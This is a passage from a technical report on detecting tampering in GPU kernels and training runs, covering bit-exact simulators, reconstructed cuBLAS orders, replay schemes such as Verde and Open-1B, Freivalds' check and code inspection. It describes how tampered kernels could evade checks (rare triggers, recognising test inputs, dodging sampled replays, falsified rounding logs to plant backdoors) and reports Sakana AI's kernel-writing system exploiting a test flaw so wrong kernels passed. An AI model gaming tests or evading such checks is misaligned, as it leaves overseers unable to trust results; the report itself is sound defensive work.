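The procedure also casts doubt on the four-term example mentioned earlier. Badash and colleagues report a result of 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. The chip multiplies the entries of [65504, 1, −65504, 1] by those of [1, 0.001, 1, 0.001] and adds the products. The leading bit of 65504 is 2¹⁵, so the smallest bit an Ampere chip keeps when adding to it is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Each small product is only about 0.001, so the chip drops both and returns 0. The L40S and the A100 share this procedure, so both should return 0. Hopper keeps one more bit, so it would truncate each small product to about 0.00098 and return about 0.0020. The A100 figure may therefore have come from a Hopper chip, or from a kernel that adds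 the terms in another order.

Hawkeye covers NVIDIA's Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper generations and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 (E4M3) formats. It doesn't cover the newer Blackwell chips or any AMD chips. In tests on 100,000 random pairs of 16 × 16 matrices, the simulator's results matched the chips' results bit for bit.

The simulator took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, while a data-centre GPU needs well under a millisecond. But a checker can recompute single entries, which take about 3 microseconds each. The 0.0001 shift in the earlier example moved about one in 78 BF16 results to a neighbouring number. Recomputing a sample of 1,000 entries would take about 3 milliseconds and would miss that shift only about once in 400,000 attempts.

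### From one instruction to cuBLAS

Badash and colleagues compared Hawkeye only with kernels they had written themselves, not with cuBLAS. A cuBLAS kernel runs many Tensor Core instructions for each result and may split the sum among several groups of threads, so a checker also needs to know how the kernel combines the partial results. The researchers left convolutions, attention and complete models to future work.

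*Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents FPRev, a tool that finds the order in which a library adds numbers without access to its code. FPRev sets every number in a sum to 1, except for one huge number M and its negative, −M. Any 1 that the library adds to M or −M before the two cancel is rounded away, so the result is the number of 1s added after the cancellation. Suppose a library adds eight numbers in neighbouring pairs and then adds each pair to a running total. With M in third place and −M in fifth, the result is 2, because only the last pair is added to the total after the cancellation. Repeating the test with M and −M in different positions reveals the whole order, in at most about n² runs for n numbers.

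Xie and colleagues used PyTorch to run FPRev on cuBLAS's FP16 multiplication. They found that a V100 added 4 products at a time to the running total, an A100 added 8 and an H100 added 16. The last two figures agree with Hawkeye's. But FPRev recovers only the order of the additions, so it can't predict a result's exact bits. A kernel could also add a small bias at the end without changing that order.

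*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about cuBLAS itself. They reconstructed its matrix multiplication in Triton, using similar cancellation tests and records of which kernels cuBLAS launched. In one case, each output entry was a sum of 576 products. They put a tiny value at the start of the sum and moved a cancelling pair of large values along it. The tiny value first survived when the pair reached position 192, showing that cuBLAS had begun a separate partial sum there. Another boundary at 384 showed that it split the sum into three equal parts.

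cuBLAS chooses among such methods according to the matrix sizes, the chip and the library version. On a GB300, a Blackwell chip, Yang and colleagues tested 110,813 random combinations of matrix sizes in FP16, with ten sets of inputs for each. Their kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on all but 60, and they traced those 60 to a bug in cuBLAS. They got similar results on a GB200 and an H100, and in FP8.

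So outsiders can reproduce closed cuBLAS kernels exactly, at least for matrix multiplication. But these Triton kernels run on the same kind of chip and pass through the same closed assembler, ptxas, so tampering with ptxas could affect the reference too. A checker could avoid this by combining the order that Yang and colleagues recovered with a simulator of the chip's instructions and running both on an ordinary processor, though neither group tried this.

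A reference derived from the suspect library can also inherit tampering. If an attacker had already changed the order of addition, the reference would reproduce that change. It would not reproduce a bias added to the results, because no order of addition would produce the biased results. Tampering whose trigger never fired during the reconstruction would not appear in the reference either. A checker should therefore derive the reference from a copy of the library obtained earlier or by another route, and use it to test the copy intended for the run.

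### What an exact reference takes away from an attacker

If the correct BF16 result is exactly 1, PyTorch's default tolerance accepts seven different numbers, from 0.984375 to 1.015625. An attacker can choose any of them, which gives about 2.8 bits of freedom. If every result in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix leaves similar room, the attacker has nearly 6 megabytes of freedom in a single multiplication, enough to hide an elaborate pattern. An exact reference accepts only one number for each result, so the attacker can't change any result that the checker compares without being detected.

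Yang and colleagues found that, for certain matrix sizes, one cuBLAS method divides a long sum into whole blocks and omits the remainder. When they multiplied two matrices filled with ones, each entry of the product should have equalled the number of terms in the sum, 8,648, but cuBLAS returned 8,640 because it had left out the last eight. PyTorch's default tolerance for FP16 would allow an error of about 8.6 here, so a test using it would accept the wrong answer. The bug doesn't affect PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication, which never selects this method, but it went unnoticed in at least two major versions of cuBLAS.

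Requiring an exact match is fair only if the reference is correct for the chip, library version, settings and matrix sizes in use. Otherwise, legitimate differences in the order of addition will look like tampering.

### Simulators that cover more chips

*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers far more hardware than Hawkeye, simulating the floating-point matrix instructions of eight NVIDIA generations, from Volta to RTX Blackwell, and of AMD's CDNA2 and CDNA3. The simulator matched the chips bit for bit on more than a million sets of random inputs per instruction. The paper also confirms that FP8 sums have low precision on Hopper and shows that they are more precise on Blackwell.

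In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) argue that specially designed tests, like most of Hawkeye's, find only the features that someone thought to look for. They therefore use such tests to build a first model, compare it with the chip on random inputs, study any mismatches, and repeat until they find none. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends this kind of software model to three generations of AMD chips.

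Valpey and colleagues (2025) built a formal model of three older generations of NVIDIA GPUs, and dispute earlier reports that their Tensor Cores round towards zero when adding. Because these studies sometimes disagree, a checker should test any simulator against the particular chip, and preferably compare two simulators written by different groups.

| Work | What it recovers | Chips | Reported agreement |
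|---|---|---|---|
| Badash and colleagues, Hawkeye | one matrix instruction | Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper | 100,000 random multiplications |
| Xie and colleagues, MMA-Sim | all floating-point matrix instructions | eight NVIDIA and two AMD generations | over a million random input sets per instruction |
| Khattak and Mikaitis | matrix instructions | eleven NVIDIA GPUs, from V100 to B200 | about 10 million random inputs |
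| Xie and colleagues, FPRev | a library's order of addition | several CPUs; V100, A100, H100 | provably correct if the order is fixed |
| Yang and colleagues | cuBLAS matrix multiplication | H100, GB200, GB300 | every tested size except those with the cuBLAS bug |

### Choosing inputs that can expose a change

Random numbers are easy to generate and good at exposing changes that affect most calls. But they need to vary widely in size, because different orders of addition often give the same result when all the numbers in a sum are similar. Yang and colleagues therefore tested their faster kernels on ordinary random inputs and on inputs spread across the format's usable range. They also checked that their test could fail by running it on a deliberately broken kernel. Any checker can do the same with little effort by planting a small bias, a missing term and a wrong order of addition, and seeing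 which ones the test detects.

Extreme inputs, such as very large numbers, zeros and numbers close to zero, exercise code that random inputs rarely reach. The exact product of matrices of ones is easy to work out, so a wrong result shows how many terms are missing.

The sizes of the test matrices matter as much as their values. On an H100 with a recent cuBLAS version, the missing-terms bug affected 2,714 of about 1.5 million multiplications of different sizes, so a test at a few convenient sizes would almost certainly have missed it. A training run uses a limited set of sizes, so the checker can list them with a profiler and test each one using the run's formats and settings.

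Inputs captured from real training have patterns that random matrices lack. The FlashAttention failure described earlier depended on tied attention scores and on columns of mostly negative numbers, a combination that developed during the run. A checker should therefore capture matrices, including gradients, from several layers and several stages of training. Before a run begins, these matrices can come from a smaller trial run.

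### Measuring the error

If the reference is exact, the checker only has to count the results that differ from it. Otherwise, the best measure of the difference depends on how an attacker might have distributed the error.

| Measure | What it reveals | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | missing terms and large changes to a few results | a small bias in every result |
| Signed average | a small shift in one direction | increases and decreases that cancel |
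| Error along a chosen direction | a pattern of increases and decreases | patterns the checker didn't try |
| Number of differing bits or results | any change, however small | changes that the test inputs don't trigger |

To measure the error along a direction, the checker gives each row and column of the error matrix E a weight and calculates

s = uᵀEv

where u holds the row weights and v the column weights, each scaled to length 1. Suppose that a kernel adds 0.0001 to some entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and subtracts it from the others, in a pattern that u and v match. The signed average can be zero, but s is 0.0001 × 4,096, or about 0.41. Independent rounding errors with a standard deviation of 0.0023 would give s a standard deviation of only 0.0023, so the pattern stands out clearly.

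Choosing the direction is the difficult part. A checker can try the directions in which the recorded gradients are largest, or look for a pattern in half of the captured calls and test for it in the other half. The second method guards against mistaking random noise for a pattern.

A smaller or rarer change takes more results to detect, as the earlier calculation showed, so a checker should decide beforehand how small and how rare a change the test has to detect.

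### Wrong kernels that passed their tests

Language models now write GPU kernels, and their mistakes show how easily a faulty kernel can pass a weak test. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which it said made many PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Programmers who tried the published kernels soon found that some were wrong or much slower than claimed. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. One outside programmer suspected that a kernel was picking up the reference's correct answer from memory the test had reused.

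A checker can prevent this by running the reference in a separate process or on another machine, and by filling the output memory with meaningless values before each call. A kernel that does nothing leaves those values in place and fails the test.

The tasks also had weaknesses. Sakana AI had used KernelBench, a collection of kernel-writing tasks whose test compared outputs on a few random inputs with a tolerance of 0.01. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later removed tasks whose correct outputs all lay within 0.01 of zero, because a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. It also removed tasks whose output was the same for every input. Sakana AI later published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels under more varied conditions.

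The system found gaps in the test just by searching for fast kernels that passed it. Nobody designed these kernels to do harm, but an attacker who knows the test can look for such gaps on purpose.

### Rare triggers and kernels that recognise a test

Even a test with an exact reference covers only the inputs the checker tries. Khattak and Mikaitis calculate that a sum of just 16 products of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. Ten million random tests cover a negligible fraction of these. Such tests give good evidence about ordinary arithmetic, because the same circuits handle every input in much the same way, but almost none about a hidden branch that runs only on one chosen pattern.

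Chen and colleagues distinguish between a compiled classifier that gives the same label as the original for every possible input and one that does so for every input in a finite sample. A test can establish only that the labels match on the sample. Their backdoored models, described earlier, would pass such a test if the sample contained only clean inputs.

A tampered kernel could also behave correctly whenever it seems to be under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Test inputs such as FPRev's, which consist of ones and two huge numbers, are easy to recognise. A kernel might also detect that the matrices are unusually small, or that it has not received the long, regular sequence of calls that training produces. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude libraries whose order of addition depends on the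 input values, so FPRev offers no assurance about a kernel that behaves this way.

Replaying captured training inputs removes the most obvious signs of a test, but a kernel might still detect that it is running outside the training job. A better test saves the inputs and outputs of calls during the real run and compares them with the reference elsewhere. The checker should choose these calls at random, without announcement, and only after the kernel has returned its result, so that the kernel can't detect during the computation whether the call will be checked. Choosing afterward is often practical because training keeps many of a multiplication's inputs in memory for the backward pass.

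If the checker samples one call in 10,000, an attacker who alters 46,000 calls has a 99% chance of being caught at least once, provided the comparison always detects an altered call. An attacker who alters only 100 calls has a 1% chance. Sampling therefore works best against tampering that needs many small alterations to change the weights, and poorly against tampering that needs only a few large ones.

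The copied data must also be genuine. The copy passes through the driver, and a tampered driver could supply false inputs or outputs. Live sampling does not reveal a trigger that never occurs in the training data and that the attacker intends to use only after the model's release.

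## Replaying training steps

Testing individual kernel calls leaves out the code between them, such as the weight update and the exchange of gradients between chips. A *replay* covers that code too. The checker takes the weights and data recorded just before a training step, recomputes the step, and compares the result with the weights the laboratory recorded after it.

### Why the replay needs different software

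Suppose a tampered kernel adds 0.0001 to every result. If the checker replays the step with the same copy of the library, the replay makes the same additions and ends with the same weights, bit for bit. Deterministic software doesn't help, because it only guarantees that the replay repeats the tampering exactly.

The company service that Alves and colleagues describe has this weakness. When someone challenges a language model's output, a committee of verifiers reruns the model and votes on whether the bytes match. Every verifier must use the approved container and the same type of chip as the original run. The rerun can expose an operator who swapped in a cheaper model or a modified library, but not a change that was already in the container when the company approved it.

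A replay with the same software therefore tests whether the laboratory ran the software it declared. Testing the software itself requires independent code. New kernels compiled with the same copy of ptxas would be affected by any tampering in it, just as a reference implementation would be. A replay on a CPU avoids ptxas.

But independent code normally adds numbers in a different order and gets slightly different results, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering. The checker can require identical bits only if it and the laboratory agree on how every operation rounds. The simulator by Badash and colleagues does this for matrix products by imitating the chip. In other researchers' methods, the laboratory logs its rounding decisions, or all hardware follows the same order of operations.

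### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, propose a way to replay training on a different type of chip, whose results differ only in the last digits. The trainer computes each layer in a higher precision than the model needs, for example 64-bit instead of 32-bit, and then rounds the result to the lower precision. An auditor does the same on the other chip, and the rounding usually removes the difference.

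Rounding to a lower precision fails when a result lies almost halfway between two numbers that the lower precision can hold. For example, in a format that holds only whole numbers, the trainer's 2.5001 rounds to 3, but the auditor's 2.4999 rounds to 2. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded up, and the auditor uses the log to round up too.

The auditor must not copy every rounding direction. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and the auditor gets 3.0001, both round to 3, but the trainer rounds up and the auditor rounds down. An auditor who copied "up" would get 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when the result is far enough from the number it rounds to. A minimum distance of about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring numbers worked in practice.

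Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights. The trainer and the auditor got identical weights for every pairing of three NVIDIA chips. Without the log, rounding alone did not keep the weights identical. The prototype slowed the trainer by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

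Storage is the larger problem. Each entry in the log has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte. After compression, the GPT-2 log still took about 20 megabytes per step of only 512 tokens, or about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run of 400 billion tokens would produce about 16 petabytes, even for a model this small. Almost all of it would be useless, because the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step.

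A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows the auditor's chip and can predict which results will fall near a halfway point. With n such results, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. In their experiments, the trainer would have about 25 bits of freedom per step, compared with nearly 6 megabytes in a single large multiplication under PyTorch's default tolerance. They argue that this is too little to plant a chosen backdoor, but leave a full analysis to future work. An auditor should accept a logged rounding direction only if their own result is also near the halfway point, or the trainer could dictate how any number is rounded.

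The experiments used PyTorch with one version of CUDA on all three chips. The method should also work with an independent library whose results are close enough, but Srivastava and colleagues did not test this. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) objects that nothing guarantees the differences will stay in the extra digits.

### Fixing the order of operations

Arun and colleagues wrote new kernels instead. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that wants to connect many untrusted computers into a market for machine learning. Their library, RepOps, carries out the additions in each operation in the same order on every chip. For a matrix product C = AB, every entry is

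C_ij = ((A_i1 B_1j + A_i2 B_2j) + A_i3 B_3j) + …

The chip can compute many entries at once because they don't depend on each other, but it has to add the terms within each entry from first to last. Microsoft's open-source library RepDL had already controlled the order of operations for the same purpose.

The slowdown depends on the chip and the model. For large matrices, RepOps took about 35% longer than PyTorch on a T4 and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090, although the paper's introduction gives a slowdown of less than 30%. With RepOps, training a Llama model of about a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4. These tests ran both libraries in FP32, which large training runs mostly avoid because other formats are much faster. This version of RepOps could also use only one GPU per replay.

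### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Once honest parties always get identical bits, any difference means someone made a mistake or cheated. Verde is a procedure for finding out who, without repeating the whole run. Two trainers run the same training job, and a *referee* with little computing power settles any disagreement.

The trainers first commit to their results with hashes. They arrange these in a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. Changing any item changes this final hash, and a short list of intermediate hashes is enough to prove that an item belongs to the tree. If the final hashes of the two runs differ, the procedure continues as follows:

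1. Each trainer sends hashes of the training state at, say, 20 points in the run. The referee finds the first point at which they differ.
2. The trainers rerun only the segment before that point, record hashes at 20 points within it, and repeat this until they reach a single step.
3. For that step, each trainer lists every operation in the forward pass, backward pass and weight update, with hashes of its inputs and outputs.
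4. The referee finds the first operation for which the lists differ.
5. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the agreed model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes the operation.

In a run of 8,000 steps, the trainers would repeat a segment of 400 steps and then a segment of 20 steps, which together make up about 5% of the run. The referee recomputes at most one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

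The procedure's main benefit for someone investigating a library is that it identifies the operation where the results first diverge. The investigator then knows which kernel to examine and has inputs that trigger the difference. Comparing only the final weights would not reveal which operation was responsible, because after thousands of steps nearly every weight would differ.

Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, but this assumes that the honest trainer and the referee use untampered software. If both trainers use the same tampered library, their hashes match and no dispute begins. If only one trainer uses it but the referee does too, the referee accepts the wrong result. Verde also requires a second complete training run, which at least doubles the computation. A checker can avoid this by replaying only a sample of steps.

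### Open-1B, a run built for replay

Gensyn released Open-1B, the language model mentioned at the start, in September 2026. Donaghy and colleagues designed its training run so that an auditor can replay any step on one device, which can be an NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. They trained the model's 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 chips in six machines. The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of active training.

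Besides fixing the order of additions inside each kernel, RepOps replaces the very smallest numbers with zero everywhere, because some chips do this. It also forbids the fused instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding. To take an average, an ordinary processor divides directly, while CUDA multiplies by a reciprocal. The results can differ in the last digit, so RepOps multiplies by the same stored reciprocal on all hardware.

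Each of the 48 chips computes a gradient from its share of the data, and the cluster has to add these up. Donaghy and colleagues found that a plain sum on one device matched NVIDIA's communication library only to about one part in 10¹¹. They replaced this library's addition with their own. Within each machine, the gradients are summed from the first chip to the last. The six machine totals are then combined as

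((g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃)) + (g₄ + g₅)

A replay on one device follows the same grouping.

Random numbers must also be reproducible. An ordinary generator updates an internal state after each number, and on a GPU the result can depend on how thousands of parallel lanes share the work. Open-1B sets the initial weights with a *counter-based* generator called Philox, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on how the work is divided. This also addresses an attack described earlier, in which someone tampers with the random numbers but leaves the arithmetic correct, because a checker who has the seed can compute any initial weight with independent code. Gensyn chose the seed, 42, on its own.

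The seed also determines the order of the data. The software shuffles the documents, joins them into one stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. Each step uses a fixed range of windows, and adding chips changes only which chip processes which window. A checker can therefore regenerate the stream and detect a malicious batch order.

At every step, the cluster also records hashes of the data, weights, gradients and optimiser state, the running averages that the update rule needs. It saves the full state every 100 steps. To replay a step, the auditor's device:

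1. loads the state from before the step and checks its hash;
2. regenerates the windows for the step;
3. computes the gradients of all 48 chips, one chip after another;
4. adds them in the cluster's order;
5. updates the weights and compares the new hashes with the recorded ones.

### What Open-1B cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared the speed of RepOps and ordinary PyTorch using the same model, data and cluster. The table gives speeds in thousands of tokens per second, excluding hashing time.

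| Software and format | 8 chips | 48 chips |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, BF16 | 288 | 1,136 |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23.6 | 129.1 |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit integers | 42.1 | 217.5 |

The actual run used the version in the last row, which was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on 8 chips and 5.2 times slower on 48. These figures compare different number formats. When both used BF16, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on 8 chips and 8.8 times slower on 48. The gap is smaller on the larger cluster partly because its slow network slowed PyTorch more than RepOps.

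Hashing took another 6 seconds per step. With hashing included, the integer version was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch on 48 chips. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the chips.

Integers suit reproducible training because adding them involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. Rounding occurs only when the software converts between integers and floating-point numbers. But the 8-bit format also changed the model's loss, which by the end differed by about 0.2 from a comparison run in BF16. The final loss on held-out text was 2.58. A laboratory would have to weigh the difference in loss as well as the lower speed.

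If the checker has the same chips as the laboratory, a kind of reproducibility with less overhead may be enough. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites a measurement in which a deterministic backward pass for FlashAttention-3 reduced throughput by up to 37.9%. The deterministic setting only makes that kernel repeat its own results, so it doesn't help a checker who wants to use different code.

A laboratory could also keep cuBLAS and let the checker simulate the chip's arithmetic. At the speeds reported for Hawkeye, simulating the matrix products in a typical Open-1B step would take roughly five months on the processor used in those tests, because they involve about as much arithmetic as 280,000 products of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The simulator is therefore better suited to checking a sample of individual results than a whole step.

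### Trusting the checking library

Donaghy and colleagues work for the company whose product they describe. They released the training code and the audit tool but call RepOps proprietary. Their paper explains how to audit a training step but gives no results from outside audits.

Open-1B also used RepOps for both training and replay, so if someone added a small bias to an operation in all versions of RepOps, a replay would reproduce it exactly. A replay would also reproduce an honest mistake. Donaghy and colleagues fixed one such error in an early attempt, when their attention kernel returned zero for part of the gradient. The kernel could have returned the same wrong zeros in every replay. They discovered the error because the gradients slowly grew during training, not because any hashes differed.

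Replaying on other hardware can still expose tampering with ptxas or the NVIDIA driver. Such tampering could alter the training run but not a replay on an ordinary processor, so the hashes would differ. To test RepOps itself, the checker would need a second implementation written by someone else. This would be easier to write than an imitation of cuBLAS, because a fixed order of operations can be published as a specification. For a matrix product, the specification is little more than the formula above. The second implementation can be slow, as long as it replays only a few steps.

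### How many steps to replay

A checker who demands identical bits will detect a tampered step whenever they replay it with untampered code. The remaining question is whether their sample includes one. If the run has N steps, t of them tampered, and the checker replays m steps chosen at random, the chance of including at least one tampered step is approximately

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵗ

The table applies this to the 80,957 steps of Open-1B. The last column assumes that one H100 runs at an eighth the speed of the eight-chip machine, or about 16 minutes per step.

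| Tampered steps | Chance that 300 replays find one | Replays needed for a 95% chance | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 (1%) | 95% | 300 | 3 days |
| 100 | 31% | 2,400 | 26 days |
| 10 | 3.6% | 21,000 | 7.5 months |
| 1 | 0.4% | 77,000 | 2.3 years |

The number of replays needed to catch tampering in 1% of steps hardly depends on the length of the run. A run of a million steps would also need about 300. To catch tampering in ten steps, the checker has to replay about 26% of the run, whatever its length.

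Like sampling kernel calls, replaying a sample of steps works least well against tampering that needs only a few large changes, such as an extension that overwrites some weights once. The checker is more likely to catch this by also replaying the steps in which the weights changed most, but an attacker who expects this can keep each change to an ordinary size. The laboratory has to hand over all the hashes before the checker chooses the steps, because otherwise the laboratory could tamper only with steps that nobody will replay.

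These figures also assume that the checker can start at any step, but Open-1B saved its full state only every 100 steps. Each saved state is about 16 gigabytes, so saving one at every step would require about 1.3 petabytes. The laboratory could instead rerun the steps since the last saved state and hand over the resulting state, whose hash the checker would compare with the recorded one. On average this would take the cluster about 23 minutes per request, or nearly five days for 300 requests.

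Replaying whole intervals between saved states can miss tampering that is concentrated in a few of them. Suppose an attacker puts 800 tampered steps into eight of the run's 810 intervals. Replaying three randomly chosen intervals, which contain 300 steps in total, would expose the tampering only about 3% of the time, compared with about 95% for 300 steps chosen separately. The advantage of replaying whole intervals is that the checker needs only three starting points.

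### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic in a step, and there is a way to check one that is much cheaper than recomputing it. The method is called Freivalds' check, and *Maverick* (2026), a paper on verifying language model outputs, uses it for this purpose. Suppose that a library claims that AB = C. The checker picks a random row of numbers r and tests whether

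(rA)B = rC

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the library returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), rA is (4, 6) and (rA)B is (62, 72), but rC is (62, 73), which exposes the error. If the library had also returned 21 instead of 22, the two errors would have cancelled for this r, so r has to be random and unknown to the library.

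The check only multiplies a row of numbers by a matrix. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, it takes 6 × 4,096² operations, or about 100 million. Computing the product takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, over 1,300 times as many. The code is also short enough for a checker to write independently, and the checker doesn't have to know the order in which the library adds numbers.

*Maverick* works in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements and no rounding, so a correct product always passes. If the field has two billion elements, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most one in two billion. The method saves no computation when the original operation multiplies a matrix by a single column, but this rarely matters in training, because each operation processes a whole batch of inputs at once. According to *Slalom* (2018), which presents a system for checking neural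 networks from inside a secure part of a processor, checking whole batches is worthwhile on processors with larger memory, but the secure part has too little memory for it.

In floating point, (rA)B and rC differ slightly even when the library is correct, so the checker needs a threshold, which weakens the test. In the earlier example, BF16 results just above 1 have a typical rounding error of 0.0023. If r consists of random plus and minus ones, each entry of rC combines 4,096 of these errors, which typically add up to 0.0023 × √4,096, or about 0.14. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the test would catch a single wrong result only if it were off by at least about 0.7. PyTorch's default tolerance of about 0.016 would catch a far smaller error. A shift of 0.0001 in every result would typically change an entry of rC by only 0.006, too little to distinguish from rounding error.

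The check can detect much smaller errors if the kernel returns its results in FP32. Repeating the check also helps, but only if the error is large enough. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) fills r with normally distributed random numbers and finds that a wrong product passes k checks with probability pᵏ, where p depends on the size of the error and the computer's numerical precision. For an error well below the rounding noise, p is close to 1, so repetition helps little.

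Integer arithmetic would remove the need for the threshold. Open-1B multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products as 32-bit integers, so its results are exact until they are converted to floating point. A checker with access to the unconverted results could apply Freivalds' check with its full guarantee, although Donaghy and colleagues don't propose this. Attention scores, normalisation and the weight update would still need a different check.

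### Replays that accept small differences

Most laboratories train with ordinary kernels, so a verifier with independent code has to accept some difference in the results. In *proof-of-learning*, an early scheme of this kind from 2021, the trainer saves the model's weights at intervals, and the verifier recomputes the segments in which they changed most. The verifier accepts a segment if the recomputed weights at its end are close enough to the saved ones.

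Other researchers soon broke the scheme. Srivastava and colleagues cite three papers in which forged records passed verification or the scheme failed in other important cases. They attribute its weakness to the differences between honest runs, which grow from step to step. A verifier who compares weights only at the end of a long segment therefore has to allow a large difference, which a forger can exploit. Comparing weights after every step would leave a forger less room, but for GPT-2 it would require 2.78 gigabytes per step, about 140 times as much as the rounding log.

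A later scheme tests whether a model has briefly memorised the data it was just trained on. It resists several of the known forgeries, but it relies on an assumption about how models learn that may not always hold. Because it checks which data the trainer used, it may miss a biased kernel that processes the correct data.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) reduces the room for error by comparing results after each operation. Like Verde, it narrows a dispute to a single operation, then applies one of two limits to the error. The theoretical limit is the largest error that correct rounding could cause. For a sum of 4,096 products in FP32, a standard bound is about 0.00024 times the sum of the products' absolute values. Random rounding errors partly cancel, so the total error is usually far smaller. The empirical limit is therefore based on measured differences between four types of NVIDIA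 GPU. For language models, it was 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical one.

Yao and colleagues tested these limits against an attacker who knew them and added errors after each operation, calculated to change the model's answer. No attack succeeded under the empirical limits, even when they made the limits three times looser, and no honest result failed. Under the theoretical limits alone, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, succeeded.

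These are good results for checking a finished model, but they provide little evidence about training. An attacker who wants to change an answer has to do it in a single forward pass, whereas one who interferes with training can push the weights slightly in the same direction at every step. Yao and colleagues did not test this. They also used FP32 throughout and assumed that chips round to the nearest number. The Tensor Cores that Badash and colleagues examined drop the extra digits instead, so the theoretical limit would have to be derived again for them.

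The empirical limits have another weakness when the library may have been tampered with. All four types of GPU ran unmodified vendor kernels, so a bias shared by those kernels would not appear in the differences between chips. A challenger using the same kernels would also miss it. Veit warns more generally against deriving a tolerance from the measured error of the implementation under test. A checker could instead obtain a copy of the vendor's library by another route and measure how its results differ from those of an independent library.

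When the replay uses independent code, the checker should also keep the differences themselves, with their signs, for the averaging test described earlier.

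## Reading and proving compiled code

Tests and replays run a kernel on particular inputs, so they miss a hidden branch if none of those inputs triggers it. An inspector who reads the kernel's code may find the branch without knowing the trigger. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but it doesn't cover properties left out of the proof or software that handles the code afterwards.

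### Taking a closed library apart

NVIDIA supplies one tool, cuobjdump, that can extract kernels from its libraries, and another, nvdisasm, that can *disassemble* them, turning the machine code back into a list of named instructions. The list has no comments or meaningful variable names, and NVIDIA describes the instructions only briefly. According to *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), PTX, one level higher, is the lowest level with proper documentation.

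An inspector can still look for suspicious structure. A matrix multiplication normally performs the same steps whatever numbers the matrices contain. Its branches depend on the matrix sizes and on which thread is running, so a branch that depends on the numbers themselves needs an explanation. However, Driscoll and colleagues point out that kernels for sorting or picking the largest values do branch on their data, and some language models use such kernels to choose which parts of the network process a token.

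Comparing two copies of a library takes less effort than reading one. If two copies of the same version have different hashes, disassembling both shows which kernels differ and where. Comparing successive versions is harder, because NVIDIA may have changed many kernels for speed. The inspector can match kernels by name, ignore differences in register numbers, and concentrate on new branches and new memory accesses.

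Instrumentation adds measuring code to a kernel as it runs. NVIDIA's research tool NVBit does this without source code and can record which instructions a kernel executes. Instructions that never run during weeks of training are worth inspecting because they would include any dormant trigger, though they would also include harmless code for unusual matrix sizes. Instrumentation slows the kernel down and relies on the driver, and a tampered kernel might detect it.

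The volume of code is the main practical obstacle. The cuBLAS and cuDNN packages are each hundreds of megabytes and contain thousands of kernels, many of them variants for different chips, formats and tile sizes. A training run uses only a small fraction of these. If a run used 50 closed kernels of 2,000 instructions each, the inspector would have to read 100,000 instructions.

NVIDIA's licence agreement for the CUDA Toolkit, which includes cuBLAS and ptxas, is another obstacle because it has long forbidden users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the software. Laws in some countries allow exceptions, but an inspector should get NVIDIA's written permission before starting. An inspector can test a library's outputs or examine the PTX of a laboratory's own kernels without disassembling anything.

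### AI agents as readers

AI agents can already read a large compiler's source code at a price a laboratory or government could afford. Lebar spent more than $10,000 in a few hours on agents that read LLVM's source code and reported hundreds of plausible bugs. He had checked only some of the reports, and the agents were sometimes wrong. In an update a few days later, he estimated very roughly that newer software had cut the cost of finding a serious bug to a fifth of what it had been.

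There is only conjecture about whether AI agents can find bugs by reading machine code. Lebar only wondered whether a model could find bugs in ptxas by reading its assembly. Accidental bugs may be easier to find than a disguised change. A checker could measure how well agents find changes in machine code by planting small ones in open-source kernels, compiling the kernels, and giving the agents only the machine code.

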